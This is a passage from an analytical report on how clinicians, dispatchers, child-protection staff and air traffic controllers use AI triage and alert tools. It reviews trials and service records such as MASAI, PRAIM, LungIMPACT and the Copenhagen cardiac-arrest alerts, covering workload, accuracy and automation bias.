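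The improvement in cancer detection also reflects both AI triage and tomosynthesis. With the same imaging method, AI triage met the researchers' test for being no worse than double reading, which suggests that much of the improvement came from tomosynthesis. Two of the paper's authors worked for ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the AI system.

Other simulations report savings that look quite different because they use different baselines. Radiology Business' *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%* describes a study of 55,589 French mammograms. The 77% reduction applies only to second readings. If second readings are about half of all readings, the total number of readings falls by roughly 38%.

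A Dutch simulation also found a 38% saving, but as a share of all the work. Allegretto's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes how Sarah Verboom and colleagues used 41,469 examinations to test a system in which AI decided the cases it was confident about and two radiologists read the remaining 62%. They chose the confidence thresholds on half the data and tested them on the other half, which guards against thresholds that work only on the cases used to set them. Cancer detection was the same as with ordinary double reading.

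The Dutch system might save less than 38% of the hours. Verboom found that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations that the AI was unsure about, which suggests that those examinations are harder. If harder examinations take longer to read, removing the easy ones reduces the hours by a smaller percentage than it reduces the number of readings.

### When radiologists see the AI's answer

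In these simulations, radiologists save time by not reading some examinations. An aid that advises on every case would have to save time by making each reading faster. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists took a similar time with and without such advice. Most were paid by the case, so they had a reason to work faster if the advice made that possible.

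In the experiment, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past cases at Stanford. The researchers varied whether participants saw the AI's estimated probability for each disease and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as symptoms and laboratory results. They measured accuracy by agreement with the combined judgement of five experienced chest radiologists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test.

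The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists, yet showing them its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average, while showing them the clinical history did. Their estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, so they weren't ignoring it. They became more accurate when the AI was very confident and less accurate when it was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine evidence. In simplified form:

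log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own evidence)

An ideal reader gives the AI's evidence (b) and her own (d) a weight of 1 each, and counts only what the AI adds to what she already knows. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own evidence (b < d), which the researchers call automation neglect. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own judgement, although both relied on the same X-ray.

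In an invented case that combines these two mistakes, a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds of disease at 3 to 1. The AI's prediction would multiply the odds by 4 if it were independent, but the AI has detected the same shadow, so its prediction should multiply them by only 1.2, giving 3.6 to 1. If she treats the prediction as independent but gives it half its weight (b = 0.5), she multiplies her odds by √4, or 2, and reaches 6 to 1, which is too confident even though she discounted the AI.

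In the model, a person who underweights the AI's advice still gains something from it, so underweighting alone can't make the advice harmful. But counting the same evidence twice can leave her worse off than if she had never seen the AI's prediction.

The researchers then asked who should diagnose each case, weighing errors against radiologists' time. If radiologists combined the evidence perfectly, the AI would decide the clear cases alone, and a radiologist who could see its prediction would decide the others. Given how radiologists actually behaved, the best arrangement assigned most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who couldn't see its prediction, and very few to a radiologist assisted by AI.

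This argument supports a filter over an aid that advises on every case. A filter could also save time, since radiologists would never open the cases assigned to the AI. But the best division of cases could change with practice. The participants had studied 50 example cases with the AI's output, far less experience than months of daily use would give them. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that many more cases should go to assisted radiologists if they learned to combine the evidence correctly. Clinics would also need to audit the cases that the AI decided alone.

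### What a simulation assumes about readers

A retrospective simulation can't show how radiologists would respond to a filter. It replaces some of the original readings with the AI's decisions and usually leaves the rest unchanged, but those remaining readings come from radiologists who were looking at every examination, most of them normal. The Córdoba researchers acknowledged that they couldn't tell how radiologists would perform when reading only the most suspicious 30% of examinations.

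If a filter removes 70% of examinations but hardly any cancers, cancer becomes about three times as common among those that remain. According to signal detection theory, radiologists should then recall women on weaker evidence, which would create more follow-up work. They might search more carefully, as people tend to when targets are more common. They might also tire more quickly without easy cases in between. The old readings reflect none of these changes, so accuracy and time per reading could each be better or worse than the simulation predicts.

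The simulation also assumes that nobody checks the examinations the AI has cleared. In the Córdoba example, the AI cleared about 11,570 tomosynthesis scans. If one radiologist opened a third of them at the usual 64 seconds each, this would take about 68 hours and cancel the 66 hours saved by moving from standard mammograms to tomosynthesis with AI. A clinic might require such checks after a missed cancer, or because the law holds its radiologists responsible for every result. Radiologists might also start with many checks and do fewer as they came to trust the AI, which would save more time but make them less likely to notice a decline in its accuracy.

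Researchers who simulate thousands more examinations would still have to assume that radiologists behave as they did before the AI. To find out whether the saving lasts, they have to let the AI change what radiologists read, then keep recording radiologists' hours, recalls and how many cleared examinations they open. Verboom's team was planning a prospective study of this kind.

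## Randomised trials in working services

In a randomised trial, researchers let an aid change the work of a real service and decide by chance which cases get it. Large groups formed by chance are very similar in age, illness and season, so a difference in results too big to be luck comes from the aid or from anything else the researchers changed with it.

### One reader or two

The MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial took place within Sweden's national breast-screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, four sites in south-west Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

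In the AI-supported group, software called Transpara gave every examination a risk score. One radiologist read examinations with a low or intermediate score, and two read those with a high score, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The software also marked suspicious areas, so it directed the radiologists' attention as well as allocating their work.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

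| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Readings per woman | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

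Radiologists in the AI-supported group made 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, with only seven more false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an earlier interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which showed a smaller difference in detection that could have been due to chance.

The totals don't show which part of the AI support helped. The marks may have drawn radiologists' attention to cancers they would have overlooked, or radiologists may have read more carefully when they knew an examination had a high score.

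The interval cancers matter most for judging the harm from the lost second readings, because a second reader might have caught many of them. The researchers had decided in advance to call the AI-supported method no worse if they could rule out an interval cancer rate 20% higher than with double reading. The rate was 12% lower, with an uncertainty range from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the method narrowly met this standard. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, notes that the 12% fall could be due to chance.

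Many of the extra cancers detected with AI would probably otherwise have come to light at a later screening, or never. Screening found 76 more cancers with AI, while the rates work out to about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 with AI and 93 without). Doctors therefore knew of about 65 more cancers in the AI-supported group, although random assignment should have given both groups a similar number of women with the disease.

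Most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Finding such a cancer early may save a woman's life, but treating one that would never have caused her problems does harm. The next screening round should help to distinguish the two, since early detection should leave fewer cancers to find later. Kristina Lång, one of the trial's researchers, told AuntMinnieEurope that her team plans to study that round (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*).

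### Why checking didn't cancel the saving

In MASAI, a radiologist read every examination, and the aid replaced most of the second readings. Because the service already used double reading, it could drop these and still have a person look at every woman's mammogram. A filter, by contrast, saves work by leaving cases unopened.

The remaining check may be weaker than it looks, though. A radiologist who reads an examination alone can infer that the software didn't rate it high-risk, and might only glance at it. The trial would still count that as one reading, just as the activity logs recorded a check when Manzey's students opened the right data without taking it in.

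The interval cancers limit how much harm this can have done overall, but more misses among low-risk examinations could still have been offset by fewer among high-risk ones. Lång's team is running the same AI on the control group's examinations to compare radiologists' performance at each level of risk with and without it.

The saving also depends on the service already having two readers for each mammogram. European guidelines recommend double reading, although several countries struggle to staff it, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. A service that uses one reader per mammogram would have made 53,043 readings for the women in MASAI's AI-supported group. The Swedish method would have raised that to 61,248, a 15% increase, though it might well find more cancers.

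A service in which one radiologist reads each examination would have to let the AI clear some examinations alone to save readings, using it as a filter rather than an aid. MASAI offers no direct evidence on whether this is safe, because a radiologist read all the low-risk examinations and could recall any woman the software had scored too low. An imagery unit in which one analyst looks at each picture would also have to let the software clear some pictures alone, and MASAI offers no direct evidence on the safety of that either.

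The Swedish results give the number of readings but not the time spent on them. Most of the eliminated readings were second readings of lower-scoring examinations, which are probably quicker than average. The remaining readings may have taken longer because radiologists also had to consider the AI's marks. But AI-supported readings would have to take 79% longer on average to cancel the saving. If they took 20% longer, radiologists would still save about a third of their reading time.

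As a rough estimate, the 48,444 readings avoided would have taken about 336 hours at 25 seconds per mammogram, the figure from the Córdoba simulation. That is eight or nine working weeks for one radiologist, spread over 20 months and four sites. But the AI-supported group also had 83 more recalls, each of which led to further tests. AJMC, a managed-care publication, quotes Jessie Gommers as saying that using AI could free radiologists for other clinical tasks, which "might shorten the waiting times for patients". That is a reasonable hope, but fewer readings alone don't show that waiting times fell.

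### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

In Sweden the AI changed how many people read an examination, whether or not they agreed with it, but an alert has an effect only if someone acts on it. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested such an alert at Copenhagen's emergency medical service, where nurses and paramedics answer calls. When a caller describes a cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping blood, the dispatcher has to recognise it quickly, send help and explain how to do chest compressions.

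A machine-learning model analysed each call and updated its estimate of the probability of cardiac arrest every second. If the estimate passed a threshold, a conspicuous alert could appear on the dispatcher's screen. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but if they followed it, they were supposed to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately.

During the 16-month trial the model processed 169,049 calls, including 1,110 confirmed cardiac arrests that fitted the researchers' criteria.

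| | Dispatchers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests recognised | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Other calls correctly passed over | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 55.8% | 17.8% |

Whenever the model suspected an arrest in an eligible call, the system randomly showed the dispatcher an alert or hid it. The main analysis covered 654 calls about confirmed arrests. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) with the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They took an average of 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups. They began instructions for chest compressions in 65% of calls with the alert and 62% without it.

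All 318 alerts in the first group were correct, yet dispatchers failed to recognise 22 of those arrests. The trial gives a fairer estimate of algorithm aversion than the aircraft experiments did, because the calls with hidden alerts show roughly how many arrests dispatchers would have missed without alerts. At that rate, they would have missed about 30 of the 318. The alerts therefore seem to have helped dispatchers recognise about 8 more arrests, but made no difference to the other 22.

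The 95% confidence interval for that estimate runs from a fall in recognition of almost 2 percentage points to a rise of almost 7. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect an improvement of 10 points, but dispatchers who did not see the alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so the most the alerts could have added was 9.5 points. The trial could therefore have missed a modest benefit.

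False alarms are one likely reason the alerts changed so little. In the group that could see the alerts, 2,122 of 2,581 (82%) were for calls that were not confirmed cardiac arrests. Dispatchers who had seen several wrong alerts for every right one had reason to trust their own questioning more. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the tool also did not explain how it reached its predictions. A dispatcher who doubted an alert could therefore check it only by asking the caller more questions.

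This may also explain why the alerts saved no time. Dispatchers recognised the arrest about 20 seconds after the alert appeared, and about 22 seconds after it would have appeared when the system hid it. Perhaps those who saw the alert carried on with their usual questions and acted once the answers convinced them, so that verifying the alert took up all the time it could have saved.

If dispatchers had followed every alert, they would have caught 54 more arrests across both groups and sent about 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or 28 for each extra arrest. This would have raised such dispatches by only 2.7%, partly because nearly two-thirds of the false alerts concerned calls that got a full response anyway. A service with spare ambulances would probably accept that increase, but one without them might not, because an unnecessary journey could delay help for someone else.

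Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers didn't comply with the alerts, and they regret not providing more training. That fits the 22 missed arrests, but the trial can't show whether dispatchers rejected those alerts, overlooked them or believed a caller who described something else. The same dispatchers handled both groups of calls, so they may have learned from the alerts to recognise arrests better without them, which would have made the alerts look less useful than they were.

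The trial also did not test whether dispatchers took the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient was not in cardiac arrest. It randomised only calls that the model had flagged, which left out the 15% of arrests that the model missed. Dispatchers would have had little reason to rely on the absence of an alert, because the system hid about half the eligible alerts and server problems kept the model from processing a quarter of all calls. They might start to do so in a service that showed every alert.

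### Faster reports, but no faster diagnosis

An aid that reorders a queue needs less cooperation from its users, because a flagged case can reach the front before anyone agrees with the flag. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested whether such reordering speeds up lung cancer diagnosis. In their LungIMPACT trial, they analysed 93,326 chest X-rays requested by family doctors and other primary-care staff at five English hospital trusts between July 2023 and December 2024.

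The researchers randomly assigned days, instead of patients, to prioritisation or no prioritisation. Software called qXR analysed every X-ray, and the person writing the report could see its findings on all days. On days with prioritisation, qXR also sent a notification to the worklist when an X-ray looked abnormal, so that staff could report it immediately.

| Median time from X-ray | Without prioritisation | With prioritisation |
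|---|---|---|
| To the report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| To a CT scan, all scans | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| To lung-cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| To the start of cancer treatment | 73 days | 76 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. Prioritisation also made no significant difference to how advanced the cancers were at diagnosis.

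Even if the full 13-hour gain had carried through to diagnosis, it would have shortened the 46-day wait by far too little for a trial with 558 cancers to detect. In practice, patients could lose the gain while waiting for the next step. Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, told UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust where he works, that the bottleneck was "everything that happens next": telling the patient, the CT appointment, the clinic and the specialists' meeting. National guidance calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but only 477 scans in the trial met that limit.

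Prioritisation might save less than 13 hours if a hospital used it every day. X-rays typically waited about two days for a report, so those from a day with prioritisation could overtake those left over from a day without it. Some of the time saved for the first group may therefore have been added to the second group's wait. If flagged X-rays had priority every day, they would mainly overtake unflagged ones, as in the queueing model by Thompson and colleagues.

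An earlier English trial shows that faster reporting can help when the next step is also faster. Radiographers reported chest X-rays immediately and could send patients for a CT scan the same day. The median time to a lung-cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32, which *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (2022) attributes largely to quicker progress to CT. The trial included only 49 cancers, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the contrast with LungIMPACT suggests that flagging X-rays faster helps little unless CT slots are kept free.

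The same limit would apply to a targeting cell. If an aid ranks a missile launcher first at 9.00 but the drone needed to confirm it isn't available until noon, ranking it first at 8.00 would make no difference.

LungIMPACT also reported how long patients waited for a diagnosis when the software and the person reporting disagreed. Of the 558 patients with cancer, 503 had an X-ray that the software flagged as abnormal, but the person reporting judged 53 of these normal. Those 53 patients waited a median of 106 days for their diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both classified the X-ray as abnormal.

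The 53 may not all be cases in which radiologists rejected correct advice, as they did in Copenhagen. The software looked for 29 kinds of abnormality, so it may have flagged something unrelated to the cancer, and Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few cases in which the reporter definitely made an error. The software also raised a great many flags that reviewers judged wrong. Reporters said they dismissed most false positives quickly, which limits the extra work but makes it easier to dismiss a rare correct flag too.

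The software classified the X-rays of the other 55 patients with cancer as normal, but human readers reported something abnormal in 22 of them. Whether the readers would have found more without the software is unknown, because it was available on every day of the trial.

Woznitza and colleagues knew of only one other randomised study of AI prioritisation for chest X-rays, which used the same software in Glasgow. The University of Glasgow's web page *The RADICAL Study* reports that the project evaluated 87,000 X-rays and integrated the software into nine hospitals. This shows that the software can be installed at scale, but the page gives no figures on whether patients were scanned or diagnosed sooner.

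### Nurses sorting emergency patients

The evidence is much weaker for emergency departments, where a nurse decides how soon each patient should see a doctor. The systematic review *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* covered six studies from 2020 to 2025, including observational studies and trials of systems still in development. In *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage*, Hong, Crowder and colleagues reviewed AI support for triage nurses and called its effect on clinical outcomes "poorly defined".

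*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports very large benefits from AI-supported triage in a randomised comparison from Istanbul. The study divided 18,000 adults equally among three triage methods over 23 days. Nurses used either Infermedica, an AI tool that recommends an urgency category from the patient's symptoms and history, or one of two conventional systems, the Emergency Severity Index and the Manchester Triage System. The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with the Manchester system, and complications fell from 10.25% to 4.42%.

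These results are hard to believe. Boğa excluded patients with unstable vital signs or an immediate need for life-saving treatment, who are the most likely to die in an emergency department. Yet if the reported effect on deaths comes from a straightforward comparison of the two groups, its narrow uncertainty range implies about 370 deaths among the 6,000 patients in the Manchester group. That 6% death rate would be extremely high for people who arrived in a stable condition. The paper's definition of "recovered" also includes patients who died in the department.

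The comparison was also unusual because it left out the three-colour system the hospital normally uses to sort patients. Boğa acknowledges that the single hospital and short period limit the findings, and that the results don't firmly establish cause and effect. Another hospital would need to repeat the trial, with deaths counted independently, before anyone used these figures to decide how nurses should work.

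### Rare failures, old habits and opponents

Randomisation can separate the effect of AI from that of other changes made at the same time, which comparisons over time often cannot do. Woznitza and colleagues describe a Scottish hospital where the average time to lung-cancer treatment fell from 58 days to 51 after it introduced AI for chest X-rays. The hospital had also added a radiologist, administrative support and someone to guide patients through the process, so nobody could tell how much the AI had contributed. LungIMPACT compared days with and without prioritisation at the same hospitals, with the same staff and CT scanners, so its finding that diagnosis was no faster is much more informative about the effect of prioritisation.

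Even a very large trial can miss a rare failure. Suppose the Swedish software gave low scores to one unusual type of tumour that makes up 1% of breast cancers. The AI-supported group would have contained about four such tumours. If the single reader missed all four, interval cancers would rise by four, well within the variation expected from chance. Under the trial's test, the AI-supported group could have a true increase of just under 20%, or about 18 additional interval cancers, and still count as "no worse".

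Changes in people's habits are also hard to detect, because the same dispatchers in Copenhagen handled calls with and without alerts, and the same departments in England worked on both kinds of day. If an aid gradually made people less careful in all their work, their performance would worsen both with and without it, and the comparison would show no difference. To detect this, researchers would have to assign whole teams to work with or without the aid for a long time.

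The three main trials also lasted only 16 to 20 months. LungIMPACT found no significant effect on time to CT or diagnosis in any quarter, but those times don't measure how closely people checked the software's findings. The software's developers also kept it unchanged throughout the trial. A hospital that uses an aid for years will usually receive updates, and people may trust a new version because of their experience with the old one.

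Unlike a tumour, an enemy can adapt to the software used to detect it. A trial could be large, fair and correctly analysed and still give the wrong miss rate for the following month if the enemy has since learned how to make launchers score low.

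## Records of triage aids in routine use

People who use an aid in their daily work can ignore it, use it only for easy cases or stop using it. Service records show these choices without the restrictions of a trial, often across hundreds of thousands of cases handled by experienced staff. But the cases that people handle with an aid may differ from the others for reasons unrelated to the aid.

### Radiologists who chose when to use AI

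*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. In this study, known as PRAIM, two radiologists read every examination. For each examination, each radiologist could choose between their usual software and a viewer with AI from Vara, a Berlin company whose staff helped write the paper. If either radiologist suspected cancer, a conference decided whether to recall the woman for tests.

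The viewer's AI labelled some examinations "normal" in the worklist before anyone opened them. It also provided a "safety net" for examinations that a radiologist judged clear but the AI rated highly suspicious. In those cases, a warning marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could change the verdict or keep it.

The AI group consisted of 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer. For the other 201,079, both used their usual software.

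| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, as recorded | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, as recorded | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, radiologists found 17.6% more cancers with AI (uncertainty range 5.7% to 30.8%). The small difference in recalls could be due to chance.

The adjustment was necessary because radiologists could choose which software to use for each examination. Some read the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the new viewer lacked a useful zoom function and partly because conferences ran more smoothly when everybody had used the same software. This left the comparison group with a disproportionate share of suspicious examinations. Eisemann and colleagues had not foreseen this and had to change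 their analysis to adjust for the AI's label and for which radiologists had read the examination. They gave most weight to radiologists who used both kinds of software.

The reversal in the result for recalls must come mostly from the adjustment for radiologists. The preference for easy examinations doesn't explain it, because a group with more easy examinations should have a lower recall rate, and the AI group's recorded rate was higher. It was higher both among examinations labelled normal (12 per 1,000, compared with 11) and among all the others (92, compared with 70). The radiologists who used the AI most often probably recalled more women whichever software they used. A hospital that compared the raw figures could easily have concluded that AI causes unnecessary recalls.

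Eisemann and colleagues tested their method on a sham intervention that should have had no effect. The difference in cancers found was 0.8%, which is reassuring. But the uncertainty range ran from about −10% to +12%, so the test could have missed a bias large enough to account for a good part of the 17.6%.

### How often a warning changed the verdict

On 2,233 examinations, fewer than one in 100, the viewer displayed a warning that the AI's assessment differed from the radiologist's. Radiologists changed their verdict on 1,077 of these, or 48%. The sites recalled 541 of the women, and 204 had cancer.

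Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have gone undetected. Some might have been found anyway, because a second radiologist also read each examination and could have sent it to the conference. The 204 cancers amount to about 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the adjusted gain of 1.0. The two estimates come from quite different calculations, so their rough agreement makes the overall result more believable.

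These records don't show whether radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 warnings. Some rejections will have spared women needless tests, but others may have left a cancer undiagnosed. Eisemann and colleagues planned to investigate this after two to three years of follow-up.

More than half of the adjusted gain in cancer detection was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, which may never spread. Detection of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000 women, a difference that could be due to chance. Later screening rounds should help show how many women benefited, as with the extra cancers in the Swedish MASAI trial.

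### What a "normal" label did to reading

Radiologists using the AI viewer spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations labelled normal and 30 seconds on those with neither a label nor a warning. The average was 39 seconds for examinations with the label and 67 seconds for all those without it, a difference the paper gives as 43%.

The 43% figure compares easy examinations with harder ones, so it doesn't measure how much work the AI saved. The researchers couldn't time anyone working without the AI. The labels cut total reading time by about a quarter if radiologists would otherwise have spent 67 seconds on every examination, but saved no time if they would have read the easy ones just as quickly without them.

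Faster reading could also mean that radiologists were relying on the AI's "normal" label. The best evidence on this is the number of cancers they found in examinations the AI had labelled normal. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 in 154,891 such examinations (1.3 per 10,000). Those in the comparison group, whose usual software did not display the label, found 25 in 107,164 (2.3 per 10,000). At the comparison group's rate, the AI group would have found about 36.

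This difference would be expected if the label made radiologists look less closely, but the evidence is weak. The numbers are small enough that chance could plausibly explain the difference, and they are not adjusted for which radiologists read the examinations. The AI group also recalled a slightly larger share of the women whose examinations had the label, which does not fit the idea that radiologists were clearing those examinations without a careful look. Even if the label did lead radiologists to miss 16 cancers, the warnings helped them find many more.

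Eisemann and colleagues used the records to estimate what would happen if nobody read the examinations labelled "normal". The number of readings would fall by 57%, and detection would still be 16.7% higher than in the comparison group. Like the earlier simulations, this estimate assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations as before. The figures for both groups leave out interval cancers.

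The radiologists were still getting used to the AI during these 20 months, and Vara updated its models three times. Their habits could change in either direction with longer use.

### Older computer marks on mammograms

In routine use, computer-aided detection (CAD), the earlier generation of mammogram software, fell well short of its results in early tests. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998 after promising results on selected sets of mammograms.

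The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded American network, links mammogram records to cancer registries. Between 1998 and 2002, seven of 43 facilities in its records introduced computer-aided detection (CAD). At those seven, the share of women recalled rose from 10.1% to 13.2% and biopsies rose by 20%, while the number of cancers found barely changed (4.15 per 1,000 mammograms before and 4.20 after). The share of cancers caught rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer, so the increase could be due to chance.

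The study compared results over time at facilities that had chosen to buy the software, so other changes in those years could have contributed. However, the patients and radiologists stayed much the same, and excluding the first three months of use made little difference.

A second set of the consortium's records covers digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, of which radiologists read 495,818 with CAD and 129,807 without it. By then, the recall rate was no higher with CAD, and the cancer detection rate was 4.1 per 1,000 in both groups. The 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without caught 83% of cancers with it and 90% without it.

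Comparing each radiologist's readings with and without CAD removes differences in skill between people but not differences between mammograms, and radiologists may have used CAD more often for difficult ones. The result also comes from a subgroup, so it is more a reason for concern than a firm finding.

One possible explanation for both sets of records is that radiologists at first followed too many of CAD's marks, then learned to dismiss them, but still took some reassurance from unmarked areas. The records can't confirm this because they don't include what radiologists looked at, and the change from film to digital images may also have affected recalls.

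CAD's marks gave radiologists reason to become dismissive. It placed up to four on an average mammogram, with nearly 2,000 false marks for each one that pointed to a cancer. In the German study, about one warning in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. The German viewer also showed its warning only after the radiologist had reached a verdict. Either difference could explain why the newer aid did better, and comparing the two periods can't separate their effects.

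CAD still spread rapidly. In 2002, Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, raised its payments for using CAD. Radiologists used CAD with digital images for 5% of the consortium's screening mammograms in 2003 and 83% in 2012. By then, it was costing American insurers and patients hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The number of people who use an aid, which CSIS estimates for Maven, is therefore poor evidence that the aid improves their decisions.

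### Wrong scores on a child-protection hotline

Staff at the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether a call about possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016, the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20. A statistical model calculated the score from public records about the family, such as earlier welfare cases and criminal history. The score reflected the chance that a child would be removed from home or be the subject of another call. If the predicted risk of removal reached 18, the call received a "mandatory" label, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

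Some time later, the county discovered that database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the model had treated parts of some families' histories as if they had never happened. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. They studied 11,802 cases from before and after the score's introduction, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

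Staff used the scores but didn't follow the mandatory label automatically. The share of all cases they investigated stayed at about 45% after the scores were introduced, but among cases whose recalculated score earned the label, it rose from 58% to 71%. Staff investigated 66% of the cases that displayed the label, and 57% of those that displayed it only because of the fault.

That 57% is not a rate of commission errors. The recalculated score is what the model should have displayed, not a measure of whether the child was actually in danger, and a caller may describe something alarming about a low-risk family. To measure how strongly the false label influenced staff, researchers would need to know how often staff investigated similar cases without it.

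Staff coped better with scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Cases that should have had the mandatory label had about the same chance of investigation whatever score staff saw. The outcomes of the investigations also supported these decisions. Among the families they visited with displayed scores of 11 to 15, investigators offered services to more than half of those whose score was too low and to 15% of the others.

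Scores that were too high affected decisions less, except at the very top of the scale. The study is therefore good evidence that staff avoided many omission errors, but weaker evidence about commission errors.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the main reason was access to other information. Staff had spoken to the caller and could see, in the county's records, the history that the model had processed incorrectly. This made the fault unusually easy to overcome. If somebody had entered the family's history wrongly, the records and the score would both have been wrong, and staff could have caught the mistake only through the call.

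The staff had also learned to judge calls before the score was introduced. New colleagues who had always worked with a score might be less able to notice when it looked wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave that question open.

The recalculation may make the staff look a little better than they were. Information about a family can change after a call, for example when somebody identifies a different adult as the suspected abuser. If investigations reveal such changes, some families could have a higher recalculated score because staff investigated them. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes had much less effect than the database fault, which seems reasonable given how large some of the errors were.

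Staff apparently corrected individual cases without realising that the software was faulty. The score came with no list of the facts behind it, so they could not see the false zeros. Such corrections could reassure an organisation, but they also make a fault harder to discover, because fewer bad decisions reach anyone who might investigate the software.

### Air traffic controllers and false alerts

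Air traffic control software raises a conflict alert when it predicts from two aircraft's flight paths that they will soon come too close. Many of these alerts are false. In the drone experiment by Jackson and colleagues, people complied less with an aid that raised many false alarms, so controllers might start ignoring true alerts too, which is known as the "cry-wolf" effect.

In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined whether frequent false alerts made controllers less responsive to true ones, using radar tracks from around the time of 497 alerts at five control centres. They classed 47% of the alerts as false. Controllers at centres with a higher rate of false alerts were no more likely to ignore true alerts or respond to them late, and their aircraft came too close together no more often.

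Five centres are very few for this comparison. A centre with crowded airspace might have both more false alerts and more experienced controllers, and the controllers' experience could hide the effect of the false alerts.

The more convincing evidence is that controllers had often acted before the alert, as Wickens and colleagues found. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) examined 607 conflict alerts, using voice recordings and system data, in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, a study for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control. When controllers responded to a conflict, they did so before the alert 67% of the time.

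A controller watches the radar display continuously and usually knows about a problem before the alert sounds, so the alert is a backup. False alerts do less damage because the controller can see at once whether the aircraft are converging. Staff in the hotline study also had their own evidence. Neither result is much evidence about operators who look only when an alarm sounds.

Estimates of how many alerts are useless depend heavily on the definition. Controllers at the en-route centres in the FAA study did not respond to 62% of conflict alerts, and *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (2008), by the same three researchers, classes that 62% as unnecessary. But the 2007 report estimates that 81–87% of all conflict alerts are a nuisance, because it also counts alerts about problems that controllers had already dealt with, which are correct by the software's rules but require no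 further action.

Controllers left at least 44% of the 607 conflict alerts unanswered, or roughly 270, and none of these led to an official error. This offers limited reassurance because the sample is too small to reveal rare failures. If ignoring an alert led to an error once in 100 times, 270 ignored alerts would still produce no errors about 7% of the time, and a failure that follows one alert in many thousands would hardly ever appear. The FAA had asked for the study after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly, and Allendoerfer and colleagues warn that so many nuisance alerts may make controllers less sensitive to real ones.

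Both studies also sampled only alerts, so they would miss any conflict that the software failed to predict. Neither can show whether controllers take the absence of an alert to mean that there is no conflict.

### When nobody sees the other cases

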